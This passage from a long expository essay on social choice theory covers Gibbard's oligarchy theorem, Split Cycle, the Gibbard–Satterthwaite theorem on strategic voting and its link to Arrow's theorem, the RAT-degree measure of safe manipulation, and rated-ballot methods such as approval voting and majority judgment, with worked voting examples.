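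Sen had shown in 1969 that this weaker requirement is compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions. His rule ranks x above y if everybody finds x at least as good as y and somebody strictly prefers x. If neither ranks above the other, they tie. Among the five voters above, everybody prefers B to C, so B ranks above C. The voters disagree about the other two pairs, so A ties with both B and C. These ties are not transitive, but A and B are both unbeaten, so the group can choose either of them. Sen did not recommend the rule, under which any disagreement produces a tie.

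Gibbard proved that every such rule has an oligarchy whose members each have a veto. The argument uses Step 1 of the proof of Arrow's theorem, which still works here. Weak Pareto makes the whole population decisive, so there is a smallest decisive group G. Suppose some member i of G has no veto. Then there is a profile in which i prefers x to y but the collective ranking puts y above x.

Now change the profile by moving a third alternative z, without changing anybody's preference between x and y. Let i rank x first, z second and y third. Let the other members of G put z above x and y, and let everyone outside G put z below both. By IIA, y is still above x. All the members of G prefer z to y, so z is above y, and by transitivity z is above x. But only the members of G other than i prefer z to x, and everybody else prefers x to z. So G without i prevails for z over x, and by Step 1 it is decisive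 for every pair. This contradicts the choice of G as the smallest decisive group. (If i is the only member of G, then z is above x although everybody prefers x to z, which contradicts weak Pareto.)

If a rule treats all voters alike, the oligarchy has to include everybody. In an election with thousands of voters, a candidate would then need only one voter's support against each rival to remain unbeaten, which is hardly better than Arrow's result for anyone who needs to fill an office.

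It is also not obvious that elections should be path independent, and *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) argues against requiring it. While all three candidates are in the running, the group has to be fair to each of them and their supporters. If it instead chooses between A and B and then puts the winner against C, it can ignore C in the first round and the loser in the second. In Condorcet's three-voter cycle, all three candidates are in the same position and none has a better claim than the others, but this procedure still picks one of them.

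To choose a winner, we can ask for even less, namely that collective preferences never form a cycle, so that some alternative is always unbeaten. But Julian Blau and Rajat Deb showed in 1977 that this doesn't help much either if we keep IIA. They assumed that the rule treats the alternatives alike and that extra support never hurts an alternative. Under these conditions, if we divide the voters into as many groups as there are alternatives, at least one group must have a veto. With five candidates and a rule that treats voters alike, any fifth of the electorate can therefore block a defeat, so one candidate can defeat another only if more than 80 per cent of voters prefer him or her. With at least as many alternatives as voters, a single person has a veto.

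Relaxing IIA alone leads to a similar result. Suppose we keep the collective ordering and weak Pareto, but require only that the collective ranking of x and y never reverse when individual preferences between them stay the same. Holliday and Pacuit cite Nicholas Baigent's proof that someone still has a veto when there are four or more alternatives. They add that with an ordering and weak Pareto only one person can have a veto, so the rule cannot treat voters alike.

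Their own rule, Split Cycle, relaxes both conditions. It finds the narrowest majority in each cycle and discards it, and the majorities that remain count as defeats. In Condorcet's example with sixty voters, the margins are 6 for A over B, 24 for B over C and 10 for C over A. Split Cycle discards A's win over B, so B defeats C, C defeats A, and B is the only undefeated candidate, as Condorcet had advised. B does not defeat A, so there is no collective ordering. The rule also violates IIA, since A would defeat B if the preferences about C did not complete a cycle. Split Cycle may suspend a verdict when a cycle appears, but it never reverses one. (If several candidates are undefeated, the election needs a tiebreaker.)

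### When candidates drop out

The weak point in the argument so far is that IIA is empty only when the list of candidates is fixed, and real lists change. Candidates die or withdraw, a committee's first choice turns down the job, and a town uses the same rule in its next election with different candidates. Anyone who relies on the difference between choosing and ranking has to explain why choices from different lists need not be consistent with each other.

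The Stanford Encyclopedia gives one reason to think that Arrow's theorem applies to recurring elections. If there is no good method for voting even once, with particular candidates and voters, there is presumably no good method to use repeatedly. But a "good" method here must produce an ordering. Plurality and the Borda count meet the rewritten conditions for choosing one winner from one list, so in that case there is no difficulty in the first election to carry over to later ones.

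A stronger reply concerns the same election before and after a candidate leaves. Suppose C dies after the five voters have cast their ballots. If officials leave C's name on the ballots, B wins, and A's supporters can object that a majority prefers A to B and that a dead candidate decided the result. If officials erase the name, A wins, and B's supporters can object that B was ahead until a losing candidate died. Both complaints are reasonable, and neither depends on a theory of collective rationality.

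This is a good reason to want consistency across lists, but it supports a weaker condition than Arrow's, one that covers only the winner and only lists that might really occur. In this example A is the Condorcet winner, so any rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one would choose A with or without C. The inconsistency here is a fault of the Borda count, and Arrow's theorem is not needed to explain it. But in a majority cycle, no rule that decides two-candidate elections by majority can avoid the problem. If C withdrew from Condorcet's election with sixty voters, Split Cycle would elect A instead of B. Holliday and Pacuit accept this because they think a cycle is a reason to suspend a judgement that would be sound without the cycle.

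The severity of the remaining problem depends partly on how often cycles occur. Usher thinks that a democracy can tolerate occasional spoilers as long as they are rare and roughly random, and that gerrymandering, for example, is worse. Much also depends on whether preferences stay fixed when the list of options changes. Usher calls a person irrational who chooses ham over turkey but switches to turkey when cheese becomes available. Blin retells an example by the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa that suggests such a switch can be reasonable. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant plays safe and orders steak instead of spaghetti, but then hears that there is also lobster, takes this as a sign of a good kitchen, and orders the spaghetti. A new candidate might likewise reveal something about the others, for instance by raising a subject in a debate that they had avoided.

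Candidates can also be spoilers on purpose, because they decide whether to run. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* mentions a 2001 result, analogous to Arrow's, about candidates who make this decision strategically. In the Borda example, C cannot win but has a good reason to run if C prefers B to A.

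## Gibbard and Satterthwaite: a theorem about voting, 1961 to 1977

Arrow assumed that people's orderings were already known. But election officials know only what voters write on their ballots, and voters, like candidates, can act strategically, sometimes getting a better result by misreporting their preferences. Borda had relied on voters to be honest. A more ambitious solution would be a rule under which no voter could ever gain by lying, but by about 1960 several people suspected that no acceptable rule of this kind existed.

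### The conjecture

In 1960 the economist William Vickrey connected the problem with Arrow's conditions. According to Vlek's *Allan Gibbard* (2009), he claimed that IIA and positive association together make lying useless, and conjectured that the converse also holds.

The argument for Vickrey's first claim is short if we ignore ties. Suppose a rule produces a collective ordering and elects the top alternative. A voter prefers y to x, but x wins when she reports her preferences honestly. For y to win instead, y must rise above x in the collective ordering. By IIA, that depends only on voters' reported preferences between x and y, and hers already favour y. The only relevant change she can make is to report x above y, and by positive association this cannot help y.

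The argument is of little use, because Arrow's theorem leaves hardly any rules for it to apply to. A rule that only picks a winner might still have been immune to lying in some other way, but Vickrey conjectured that it could not be.

In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson wrote that it "seems unlikely that there is any voting procedure" in which voters can never gain by voting strategically, but they proved a similar result only for a class of rules based on majorities. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved the conjecture in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* for all significant systems of voting in which chance plays no part.

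Mark Satterthwaite had independently proved the same result in his doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin. According to WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities*, he could not publish it in its original form because a journal had already accepted Gibbard's article. After reading Gibbard's proof, he wrote the version published in 1975, which ties the result to Arrow's theorem (Eichinger 2009, *Mark Allen Satterthwaite*).

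### Nine voters and a tie

Nine people elect one of three candidates by plurality, and a tie goes to the candidate whose name comes first in the alphabet. Four voters rank the candidates ABC, four rank them BCA, and one ranks them CBA.

| | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody votes honestly | 4 | 4 | 1 | A, on the tie-break |
| The last voter votes for B | 4 | 5 | 0 | B |

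The last voter likes A least, and by voting for B, his second choice, he gets B elected instead of A. Social choice theorists say that he *manipulates* the rule. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses the word as a neutral technical term for misreporting preferences strategically. Here his misreport elects the Condorcet winner, since B beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 8 to 1.

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever get a better result by misreporting preferences. For a social choice function F, this means that for every person i, every profile (R₁, …, Rₙ) and every ordering R′ᵢ that i might report instead,

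F(R₁, …, Rᵢ, …, Rₙ) Rᵢ F(R₁, …, R′ᵢ, …, Rₙ).

If Rᵢ is i's true ordering, reporting it must give i a result at least as good as reporting any other ordering would, whatever the others report.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that if F covers every profile, at least three alternatives can win, and F is strategy-proof, then F has a dictator. A dictator here is a person who always gets a favourite among the alternatives that can win. If the dictator has several favourites, other people may still influence which one wins. Gibbard imagined a "prime henchman" who chooses among them.

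The theorem assumes that at least three alternatives can win, which is a stronger condition than having three on the ballot. Suppose officials ignore every name except A and B and elect whichever of the two more voters prefer. However many other candidates the voters rank, nobody can gain by lying and nobody is a dictator. Such a rule is unsuitable for an election with three serious candidates, because at least one of them could never win.

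The condition that F must cover every profile matters as much here as in Arrow's theorem. Suppose the budget committee again has single-peaked preferences. If each member names a favourite and the median wins, the result is the medium budget. The treasurer, who wants a low budget, cannot pull the median down because his vote already counts on the low side. If he names the high budget, the median moves up to high, which he likes least. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, credits Hervé Moulin with proving in 1980 that a family of such median rules is strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked.

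### Deriving the theorem from Arrow's

A construction links the two theorems by turning a rule for picking winners into a rule for ranking. Let F be strategy-proof, and assume for simplicity that nobody is indifferent between two alternatives and that every alternative in X wins in some profile.

First we need a property that economists call *monotonicity*. Suppose x wins, and one voter then changes her ranking so that everything she had placed below x is still below it. Monotonicity means that x still wins. Suppose some y won instead. If she originally preferred y to x, she could have gained by reporting the new ranking. If she originally preferred x to y, she still does after the change, so she could gain by reporting the old ranking when the new one is her true one. Strategy-proofness rules out both cases. When several voters change their rankings in this way, the same argument applies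 to one voter after another.

It follows that y cannot win if everybody prefers x to y. If we start with a profile in which x wins and move x to the top of everybody's ranking, x still wins by monotonicity. It also still wins however people then rearrange the alternatives below it, so x wins whenever everybody ranks it first. Now suppose that everybody prefers x to y but y wins. If we move x to the top of every ranking, nothing that was below y rises above it, so y must still win. But x must win because everybody now ranks it first, which is a contradiction.

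We can now define the collective ranking. To compare x and y, lift both to the top two places in everybody's ranking, without changing anyone's preference between them. Every other alternative is now below x for everybody, so either x or y wins. Rank the winner above the other. This ranking meets Arrow's conditions:

- It covers every profile, since we can always lift two alternatives to the top.
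- It satisfies weak Pareto. If everybody prefers x to y, then after the lifting everybody ranks x first, and x wins.
- It satisfies IIA. If everyone ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the two lifted profiles differ only in the order of the alternatives below x and y. By monotonicity, the winner is the same in both.
- It is transitive. Suppose x ranks above y and y above z. Lift all three to the top of everybody's ranking, so that one of them wins. If y won, we could move z below x and y for everybody, and y would still win by monotonicity, which would rank y above x. If z won, we could move x below the other two, and z would still win, which would rank z above y. So x wins, and it still wins if we move y below x and z. Therefore x ranks above z.

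By Arrow's theorem, the collective ranking has a dictator, and this person also dictates the choice of winner. Suppose instead that F elects w when the dictator's favourite is t. If we lift w and t to the top of everyone's ranking, w still wins by monotonicity, so the collective ranking puts w above t. But the dictator prefers t to w, so the collective ranking must put t above w, a contradiction.

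Gibbard's own construction differs in a detail that makes IIA even easier to check. According to Vlek, he put all the alternatives other than x and y in the same fixed order for everyone. If each person's preference between x and y is the same in two profiles, the profiles are identical after lifting, so they have the same winner.

Monotonicity, which the argument relies on, fails for plurality, a rule that is not strategy-proof. In the nine-voter election A wins. If we lift A and B to the top of every ballot, the four BCA voters and the CBA voter all rank BAC. No one has moved anything above A, so monotonicity would require A to win again, but B wins by 5 to 4. Applied to plurality, the construction compares each pair by majority vote, which can produce cycles.

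The derivation also changes the status of IIA, the most disputed of Arrow's conditions, because the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not assume it. David Schmeidler and Hugo Sonnenschein, in *Two Proofs of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, saw this as an attractive new way of viewing Arrow's result. Some people, including Maskin and Pearce, reject IIA because they want a rule to use more of the information in the rankings. They still have to deal with this theorem if the rankings come from voters, because a rule that considers where voters rank a third candidate may give some voter a reason to misreport that candidate's position.

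### The equivalence in both directions

Gibbard had shown how to derive a collective ranking that meets Arrow's conditions from a strategy-proof rule. Kalai and Muller (1977) credit Satterthwaite with the first full proof that the converse also holds when people may have any preferences. Each strategy-proof rule corresponds to a collective ordering that satisfies IIA, citizens' sovereignty and a version of positive association. In the other direction, electing the top alternative of such an ordering is strategy-proof, by Vickrey's argument.

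According to Eichinger, Satterthwaite thought that this correspondence gave Arrow's conditions a new justification, because searching for a collective ordering that meets them is equivalent to searching for a strategy-proof procedure. The justification works for elections, where a committee that fears tactical voting has a practical reason to want IIA. It does not help much with welfare judgements, because an economist who already knows what people prefer does not have to guard against lies. When every profile is possible, both searches lead only to dictatorships, so the correspondence is more useful for explaining why they fail together.

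In 1977 Satterthwaite and Eitan Muller proved that monotonicity, the property used in the derivation above, is equivalent to strategy-proofness. Their paper, *The Equivalence of Strong Positive Association and Strategy-Proofness*, uses an older name for monotonicity, strong positive association. Klaus and Bochet call it Maskin monotonicity in *The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness*.

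We have already seen that a strategy-proof rule is monotonic. For the converse, suppose that a voter prefers y to x, and that a monotonic rule elects x when she is honest and y when she lies. Now suppose she instead submits a ranking with y first and x second. Compared with her honest ranking, nothing has risen above x, since y was already there, so x must win by monotonicity. Compared with her lie, nothing has risen above y, since y is now first, so y must win. The rule cannot elect both, so no voter can gain by lying under a monotonic rule.

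This makes it harder to say what in the theorem is "about voting". Monotonicity compares the winners in different profiles, as IIA compares collective rankings, and its definition mentions neither honesty nor ballots. We could ask whether the method used by a planning office that already knows everybody's preferences satisfies it. The connection with voting comes from the reason for wanting monotonicity, which is that people supply the rankings themselves and may gain by changing them.

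Philip Reny (2001) also showed how close the two theorems are by proving them in parallel in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*. He used Geanakoplos's method, starting with a at the top of everyone's ranking and moving b to the top of one person's ranking after another. In the Gibbard-Satterthwaite proof, the winner switches from a to b when a particular person's ranking changes. In the Arrow proof, b rises above a in the social ranking when a particular person's ranking changes. The remaining steps, which are almost word for word the same in both proofs, show that this person is a dictator. A second proof was useful partly because the details are easy to get wrong. Nipkow (2009), in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, discusses gaps that he found in the literature when he formalised these results.

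### Any kind of ballot

So far a ballot has been a ranking. Gibbard's main theorem of 1973 is more general, and he obtained the result about ranked ballots as a corollary. He defined a *game form* as a function

g: S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ → X,

where Sᵢ is the set of strategies available to person i and X is the set of possible outcomes. A strategy can be anything that a person might do under the rules, including a complete plan for what to do in different circumstances. In a two-round election with three candidates, for instance, a strategy consists of a first-round vote and a choice in each of the three possible run-offs, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. A game form also covers ballots on which voters give candidates scores or grades.

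Lying has no obvious meaning in a procedure described this generally, because a ballot may hold only a cross next to a name, which can't be true or false the way a ranking can. Gibbard therefore asked whether each voter has a *dominant* strategy, meaning one that serves her at least as well as any alternative whatever the others do. A game form is *straightforward* if every voter has a dominant strategy for every preference ordering he or she might hold.

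Plurality is not straightforward, because the last voter in the nine-voter election has no vote that is best however the others vote. If the other eight divide equally between A and B, he does best to vote for B. But if they divide equally between A and C, a vote for C elects his favourite, while a vote for B lets A win on the tie-break.

Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes is dictatorial, meaning that some player has, for each outcome, a strategy that guarantees it. The proof turns the game form into a voting rule by fixing a dominant strategy for each preference ordering that each player might have. Players report their orderings, and the rule plays the corresponding strategies for them. A false report can only change which strategy is played, and no strategy does better than the dominant one, so the rule is strategy-proof and has a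 dictator.

We still need to check that the dictator controls the original game form, in which others may play strategies that the rule never uses. Suppose the dictator plays the strategy for an ordering with x first, but some combination of the others' strategies produces a different outcome, y. Now suppose all the others like y best, and replace their strategies one at a time with the dominant strategies that the rule uses for that preference. A dominant strategy does at least as well as the one it replaces, so the outcome remains y. But everyone is now playing strategies that the rule uses, so the outcome must be x. Therefore no such combination exists.

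The need to guess what others will do is thus a general feature of procedures with no dictator and at least three possible outcomes. Blin and Satterthwaite (1977), in *On Preferences, Beliefs, and Manipulation within Voting Situations*, added that if a voter's best choice depends on her beliefs about other voters, somebody can influence her vote by giving her false beliefs. For example, a supporter of A could tell the last of the nine voters that C was level with A. That voter would then vote honestly for C, and A would win.

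### Adding chance

Gibbard's first theorem does not cover procedures that use chance, although many real rules break ties by lot. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, argues that it makes no sense to ask whether a rule with ties is open to manipulation unless we say how ties are broken. If they are broken by lot, the vote produces a lottery that gives each alternative a probability of being chosen.

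When a voting rule involves chance, a voter's ranking alone does not determine whether she would gain by lying. Someone who ranks the candidates ABC may or may not prefer B for certain to an even chance of A or C. Gibbard therefore gave each voter numerical utilities and assumed that voters maximize expected utility. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can raise her expected utility by misreporting her ranking, whatever utilities underlie her true ranking.

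Some rules that use chance are strategy-proof without having a dictator. Officials can draw one ballot at random and elect the candidate ranked first on it. A voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, so she has no reason to rank anyone above her true favourite. In the nine-voter election, A and B each win with probability 4/9 and C with probability 1/9. Officials can instead draw two candidates at random and elect the one that a majority of the same ballots ranks higher. In the nine-voter election, B beats both A and C, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so B wins with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3.

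Gibbard called these examples "unattractive" and proved that every strategy-proof rule of this kind is, like them, a probability mixture of schemes of two kinds. In a *unilateral* scheme only one voter's ballot can affect the result, and in a *duple* scheme only two fixed alternatives can win. The draw from the hat mixes unilateral schemes, one for each voter, and the vote on a random pair mixes duple schemes, one for each pair.

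If there are at least three alternatives, and we also require that an alternative never wins when everybody prefers another to it, only mixtures of dictatorships remain. The vote on a random pair fails this requirement, because officials may draw two alternatives when everybody prefers a third to both.

A mixture of dictatorships can leave everyone worse off than another outcome would. Suppose Ann gives candidate A a utility of 10, C 9 and B 0, while Ben gives B 10, C 9 and A 0. Drawing one of their ballots at random gives each an expected utility of 5, but choosing C would give both 9. Gibbard proved that if a strategy-proof rule never produces a lottery when everybody would prefer a different one, a single person is dictator. He concluded that only systems that are "otherwise grossly defective" can be strategy-proof. That is a value judgement, and someone who cares mainly about equal influence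 may find a random ballot less objectionable because it is more equal than a dictatorship. However, a candidate with one supporter among nine voters would have a one-in-nine chance of winning.

The 1977 theorem applies only to ranked ballots. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended it to any procedure with finitely many alternatives, players and strategies. If everyone always has a dominant strategy and plays it, the procedure is again a probability mixture of unilateral and duple game forms.

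### Why people confuse the two theorems

| | Arrow | Gibbard and Satterthwaite |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A preference ordering for each person | A reported ranking from each voter (in Gibbard's general version, any strategy) |
| Output | A collective ordering of all the alternatives | One winner |
| Conditions | At least three alternatives, unrestricted domain, collective ordering, weak Pareto, IIA | At least three possible winners, all rankings possible, strategy-proofness |
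| What the theorem rules out | Any social welfare function that meets these conditions without a dictator | Any social choice function that meets these conditions without a dictator |
| What it assumes about voters | Nothing about their behaviour, and there need not be any voting | They can report any ranking and want the result they like best |

Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem both apply when there are at least three alternatives, both conclude that there is a dictator, and we can derive one from the other. Satterthwaite published his version as a commentary on Arrow's conditions, and textbooks usually present the theorems together. People can sum up both as "no voting system is perfect", though the phrase fits Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem better.

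The earlier Borda example with four candidates illustrates both IIA and strategy-proofness. A overtook B when voter 1's ranking changed from ABCD to ACDB. If both rankings are his real preferences, the reversal violates IIA, which concerns how a rule responds to a difference in preferences. If ABCD is his real ranking and ACDB is a false ballot, the example shows a failure of strategy-proofness, which concerns whether a voter can gain by misreporting his preferences. He likes A best, and he gets A elected by pretending that B is his last choice.

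Meeting Arrow's conditions does not always prevent manipulation. With a single fixed list of candidates, plurality meets all of Arrow's conditions as rewritten for winners, but the last of the nine voters can still manipulate it. People who say that Arrow proved tactical voting unavoidable are therefore crediting him with Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result. Tactical voting can be a problem even when a voting rule does not produce a complete collective ranking.

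### How much a voter has to know

Like Arrow's theorem, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not address how often a rule fails. A rule fails to be strategy-proof if one voter could gain by lying in one profile. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons voters may not take such an opportunity. Since every acceptable rule fails the test, strategy-proofness alone cannot distinguish rules that are easy to exploit from rules that are hard to exploit. Later researchers looked for measures that could.

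*Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* (2013) examines what happens when a voter tries a tactic without knowing how many voters with the same preferences will do the same. Suppose nine voters use the Borda count, with two points for first place and one for second. Five rank ABC, two BCA and two CBA. If everyone votes honestly, B wins with 11 points to A's 10 and C's 6. If two of the ABC voters rank B last, A wins with 10 points to B's 9 and C's 8. But if all five do, they overshoot, and C, their last choice, wins with 11.

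A strategic vote is safe if it can never leave the voter worse off than an honest vote would, however many like-minded voters do the same. The paper proves that if there are at least three alternatives, each of which can win, and nobody is a dictator, some voter will sometimes have a reason to cast a safe strategic vote. This strengthens the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but it still does not distinguish between the rules that meet these conditions.

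Hartman and colleagues introduced another measure, the *RAT-degree* (for "risk-avoiding truthfulness"), in *It's Not All Black and White* (2025). It is the smallest number of other people's ballots that a voter must know to have a safe manipulation, meaning a lie that might help her and cannot hurt her, whatever is on the ballots she has not seen. A strategy-proof rule with n voters has degree n by definition, since even knowing every other ballot does not help. The paper applies the measure to plurality and other voting rules, as well as to other kinds of collective decision.

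Suppose the last voter in the nine-voter plurality election has seen five of the other eight ballots, four for A and one for B. C can no longer win, because even with this voter's ballot and the three unseen ones, C would only tie with A and lose the tie-break. He therefore risks nothing by voting for B, and if the three unseen ballots are all for B, his vote makes B win instead of A.

Knowing four of the other ballots would not make any lie safe for any voter. Suppose a voter's favourite is p and she is thinking of voting for q. At least four ballots are unknown to her. If all of them are for p, her honest vote gives p a majority, and if all of them are for q, her lie gives q a majority. Suppose the unknown ballots are all for p at first and change to q one at a time, and consider the first point at which p would lose if she lied. If no ballot has changed yet, an honest vote elects p by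 a majority. Otherwise, an honest vote at that point produces the same totals as the lie did one step earlier, when p still won. Either way, an honest vote elects p and the lie does not. Since she cannot exclude this case, the lie is not safe. The degree of plurality with nine voters is therefore five.

Yoshimura proves that this is the best possible result for a large class of rules. Under these rules, each voter names only a favourite and all voters are treated alike. A unanimous favourite wins, and a winner still wins if another voter switches to it. With n voters, the degree of such a rule is at most n/2, rounded up if n is odd. This result applies when there are at least three alternatives and preferences are unrestricted, so they need not be single-peaked.

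For an odd number of voters, the median rule is the only one of its family to reach this limit. A variant in which the lowest proposal wins does much worse. The committee chair described earlier, whose preferences had two peaks, ranked the high budget first, the low one second and the medium one last. If he learns that one colleague has named medium, he knows that high cannot win. He can then name low at no risk, and he will get low instead of medium unless somebody else has already named low. He needs to know only one ballot to do this, so the degree is one.

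The same measure can reverse a judgement based on counting profiles. One example is a rule that keeps the status quo unless everybody names the same alternative. Yoshimura cites an earlier result that, when there are more voters than alternatives, no other rule that treats voters alike, asks only for favourites and lets every alternative win is open to manipulation at fewer profiles. Yet the rule's RAT-degree is one, because knowing one other vote can be enough to manipulate it safely. If a voter learns that somebody else has named a compromise she prefers to the status quo, she knows that her own favourite cannot win. She can then switch to the compromise without risk, since at worst the status quo stays in place.

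A high degree does not guarantee honest voting either, since it concerns only voters who refuse any risk of a worse result. Someone who thinks a tie between A and C is unlikely may vote for B without seeing any ballots. The measure also leaves out how probable different profiles are, and it assumes exact knowledge of individual ballots. On a committee of nine, a member might learn five votes by talking to colleagues before the meeting. In a national election, voters mostly have opinion polls, which show roughly how everybody is voting but not with certainty how any particular person will vote.

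## Scores and grades instead of rankings, from 1970

Gibbard's general theorem covers any kind of ballot, but Arrow's theorem covers only rankings. On a *rated ballot*, voters give each candidate a score, a grade or a mark of approval, which can record more than a ranking does. If one voter scores A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0 and another scores them at 10, 1 and 0, their rankings are the same but they disagree about B. Arrow left out this information because he doubted that anyone could compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

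In 1970 Sen showed that adding information to ballots avoids the theorem only for some kinds of information.

### Sen's utility functions

Sen replaced each person's ordering with a utility function Uᵢ, which gives every alternative x a number Uᵢ(x). A profile is then a list (U₁, …, Uₙ), and a *social welfare functional* assigns a collective ordering of the alternatives to each profile. Most of Arrow's conditions carry over almost unchanged. IIA now requires that if everybody's utilities for x and for y are the same in two profiles, the collective ranking of x and y is the same in both.

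We still have to decide what the numbers mean. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Sen did this by asking which profiles carry the same information and requiring the functional to treat those profiles alike. Arrow assumes that two profiles carry the same information whenever they contain the same rankings. A less strict assumption is that each person's numbers also measure how strong their preferences are, but on a private scale, like a thermometer whose owner chose its zero and the size of its degree. We can then replace Uᵢ with aᵢ + bᵢUᵢ, where bᵢ is positive, without losing information, and aᵢ and bᵢ can differ from person to person.

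Sen proved that the impossibility remains under this assumption. To see why, take two profiles where each person ranks x against y the same way in both. Suppose that Ann's utilities for x and y are 3 and 1 in the first profile, and 50 and 40 in the second. Multiplying her first numbers by 5 and adding 35 gives her second numbers. The same method works for anyone who prefers one of the two alternatives, since multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order. For people who are indifferent, adding a constant is enough.

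After we have done this for everybody, the two profiles have the same scores for x and y. The conversion did not change the information in the first profile, so its collective ordering stays the same. The new version of IIA then requires the same collective ranking of x and y for both profiles. That ranking therefore depends only on each person's preference between x and y, which is Arrow's original IIA, so his theorem implies that there is a dictator.

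Utilities help only if we can compare them between people. Suppose that one unit means the same for everybody, so that the multiplier b must be the same for all, though the constants aᵢ may still differ. We can then add up the utilities, as Bentham wanted:

W(x) = U₁(x) + … + Uₙ(x).

Changing the constants adds the same amount to every alternative's total, and changing b multiplies the differences between totals by the same positive number, so neither changes the ranking. The sum meets all the restated conditions. We can calculate it for every profile, and numerical totals always yield an ordering. If everybody's utility is higher for x than for y, so is the total. The ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities for those two alternatives. Nobody is a dictator, because a large loss to one person can outweigh a small gain to any other.

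The philosopher John Rawls's difference principle suggests another rule, which ranks alternatives by how well off the worst-off person is. It requires us to judge whether Ann is better off in x than Bob is in y, but not how strong anyone's preferences are. This rule also meets the restated conditions. Comparisons between people therefore provide the escape from Arrow's result, while measuring the strength of their preferences is not enough by itself and not always necessary.

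Sen's framework does not explain where comparisons between people come from. Someone judging welfare can sometimes make them with confidence, for example when one child is gravely ill and four others would each get one more toy. Election officials have only marks on paper, so a rated ballot helps only if we can compare different voters' marks.

### Approval and score voting

In *approval voting*, which the American scholars Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn developed in the 1970s, voters approve as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. In the plurality example, four of the nine voters rank the candidates ABC, four BCA and one CBA. If each voter approves only their favourite, A wins on the tie-break, as under plurality. If the last voter approves B as well as C, B wins with five approvals.

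Both of the last voter's ballots are honest, because on each he prefers every candidate he approves to every candidate he does not. His ranking does not determine which one he will cast, so approval voting is not a function from rankings to results, and Arrow's theorem does not apply to it directly.

Harvey Mudd College's *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, a mathematics teaching page, makes this point against the belief that Arrow proved there are no good election methods. It also lists plurality among the methods outside the theorem, because voters do not rank the candidates. That seems mistaken, or at least hasty. A sincere voter's ranking determines her plurality ballot unless she has more than one favourite. We can therefore treat plurality as a function of rankings, and that function violates IIA.

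In *score voting*, or range voting, voters score each candidate on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, and the highest total wins. Approval voting is the special case with only the scores 0 and 1. Lawrence (2017), in *Economist Kenneth Arrow, Nobel Laureate, Dead at 95*, calls score voting "utilitarian voting" and says that it clearly gives consistent results. With scores in place of utilities, score voting meets the restated conditions for the same reasons that the sum of utilities does.

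However, these conditions now apply to what voters write on their ballots, which may leave out some of what they think. Under approval voting, if every voter prefers A to B but approves both, the two tie. The method then satisfies weak Pareto for the ballots but not for the preferences behind them. A scale with more steps makes such cases rarer, but it does not settle whether one voter's 7 means the same as another's.

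### Median grades

The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed a method in 2007, and at book length in 2010, in which voters grade each candidate in words, such as excellent, good, acceptable, poor and terrible. The method does not add up the grades. Doing so would make little sense, because we know their order but not whether the step from poor to acceptable is as large as the step from good to excellent. We can still find a candidate's *median grade*, the one in the middle when we list all the grades from best to worst.

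Arrow had wanted to exclude measurements of how strong preferences are. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that by admitting only rankings he also excluded grades, which in general do not measure strength.

In the following example, three voters have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which produce Condorcet's cycle.

| | Voter 1 (ABC) | Voter 2 (BCA) | Voter 3 (CAB) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
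| A | excellent | acceptable | poor | acceptable |
| B | good | excellent | terrible | good |
| C | poor | good | acceptable | acceptable |

B comes first, and A and C tie for second. Ranking by median grade always produces an ordering without cycles, because the grades have a fixed order.

With an odd number of voters, median grading also meets the other restated conditions. It handles every possible set of graded ballots, and it satisfies IIA because the ranking of x and y depends only on their grades.

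Ranking by median grade satisfies weak Pareto. More than half the voters give x its median grade or lower, and more than half give y its median grade or higher, so at least one voter does both. If every voter grades x above y, this voter does too, so x's median is higher than y's.

There is also no dictator if there are at least three voters. Suppose one voter grades A good and B poor, while all the others grade A poor and B good. The median grade is poor for A and good for B, so B ranks above A. The same example works whichever voter we choose.

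Arrow's proof fails here at Step 2, where we infer that a small group that gets its way in one profile also does so in every profile in which people divide the same way. The restated IIA allows this inference only if every voter's grades for the two alternatives stay the same. Suppose the three voters keep their rankings, but each now grades their favourite good, their second choice acceptable and their last choice poor. All three medians are then acceptable, and the candidates tie. B no longer ranks above A, although no voter has changed their ranking of the two. Arrow's original IIA, which considers only rankings, forbids this.

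Balinski and Laraki call their full method *majority judgment*. When candidates have the same median grade, it removes one copy of that grade from each and compares their new medians, repeating as necessary. With an even number of grades, the lower of the two middle ones counts as the median. In the table, A and C each lose an "acceptable". That leaves A with "excellent" and "poor" and C with "good" and "poor", so both medians are "poor". Removing those leaves A with "excellent" and C with "good", so A ranks above C, and the final order is B, A, C.

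Median grading can also override very large majorities. Suppose that 50 voters grade A excellent and B good, 50 grade A poor and B terrible, and one grades A acceptable and B good. B wins because its median grade is good and A's is acceptable, although 100 of the 101 voters prefer A. A defender can reply that the method is meant to compare the candidates' grades, not to count preferences between them.

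### Arrow's interview in 2012

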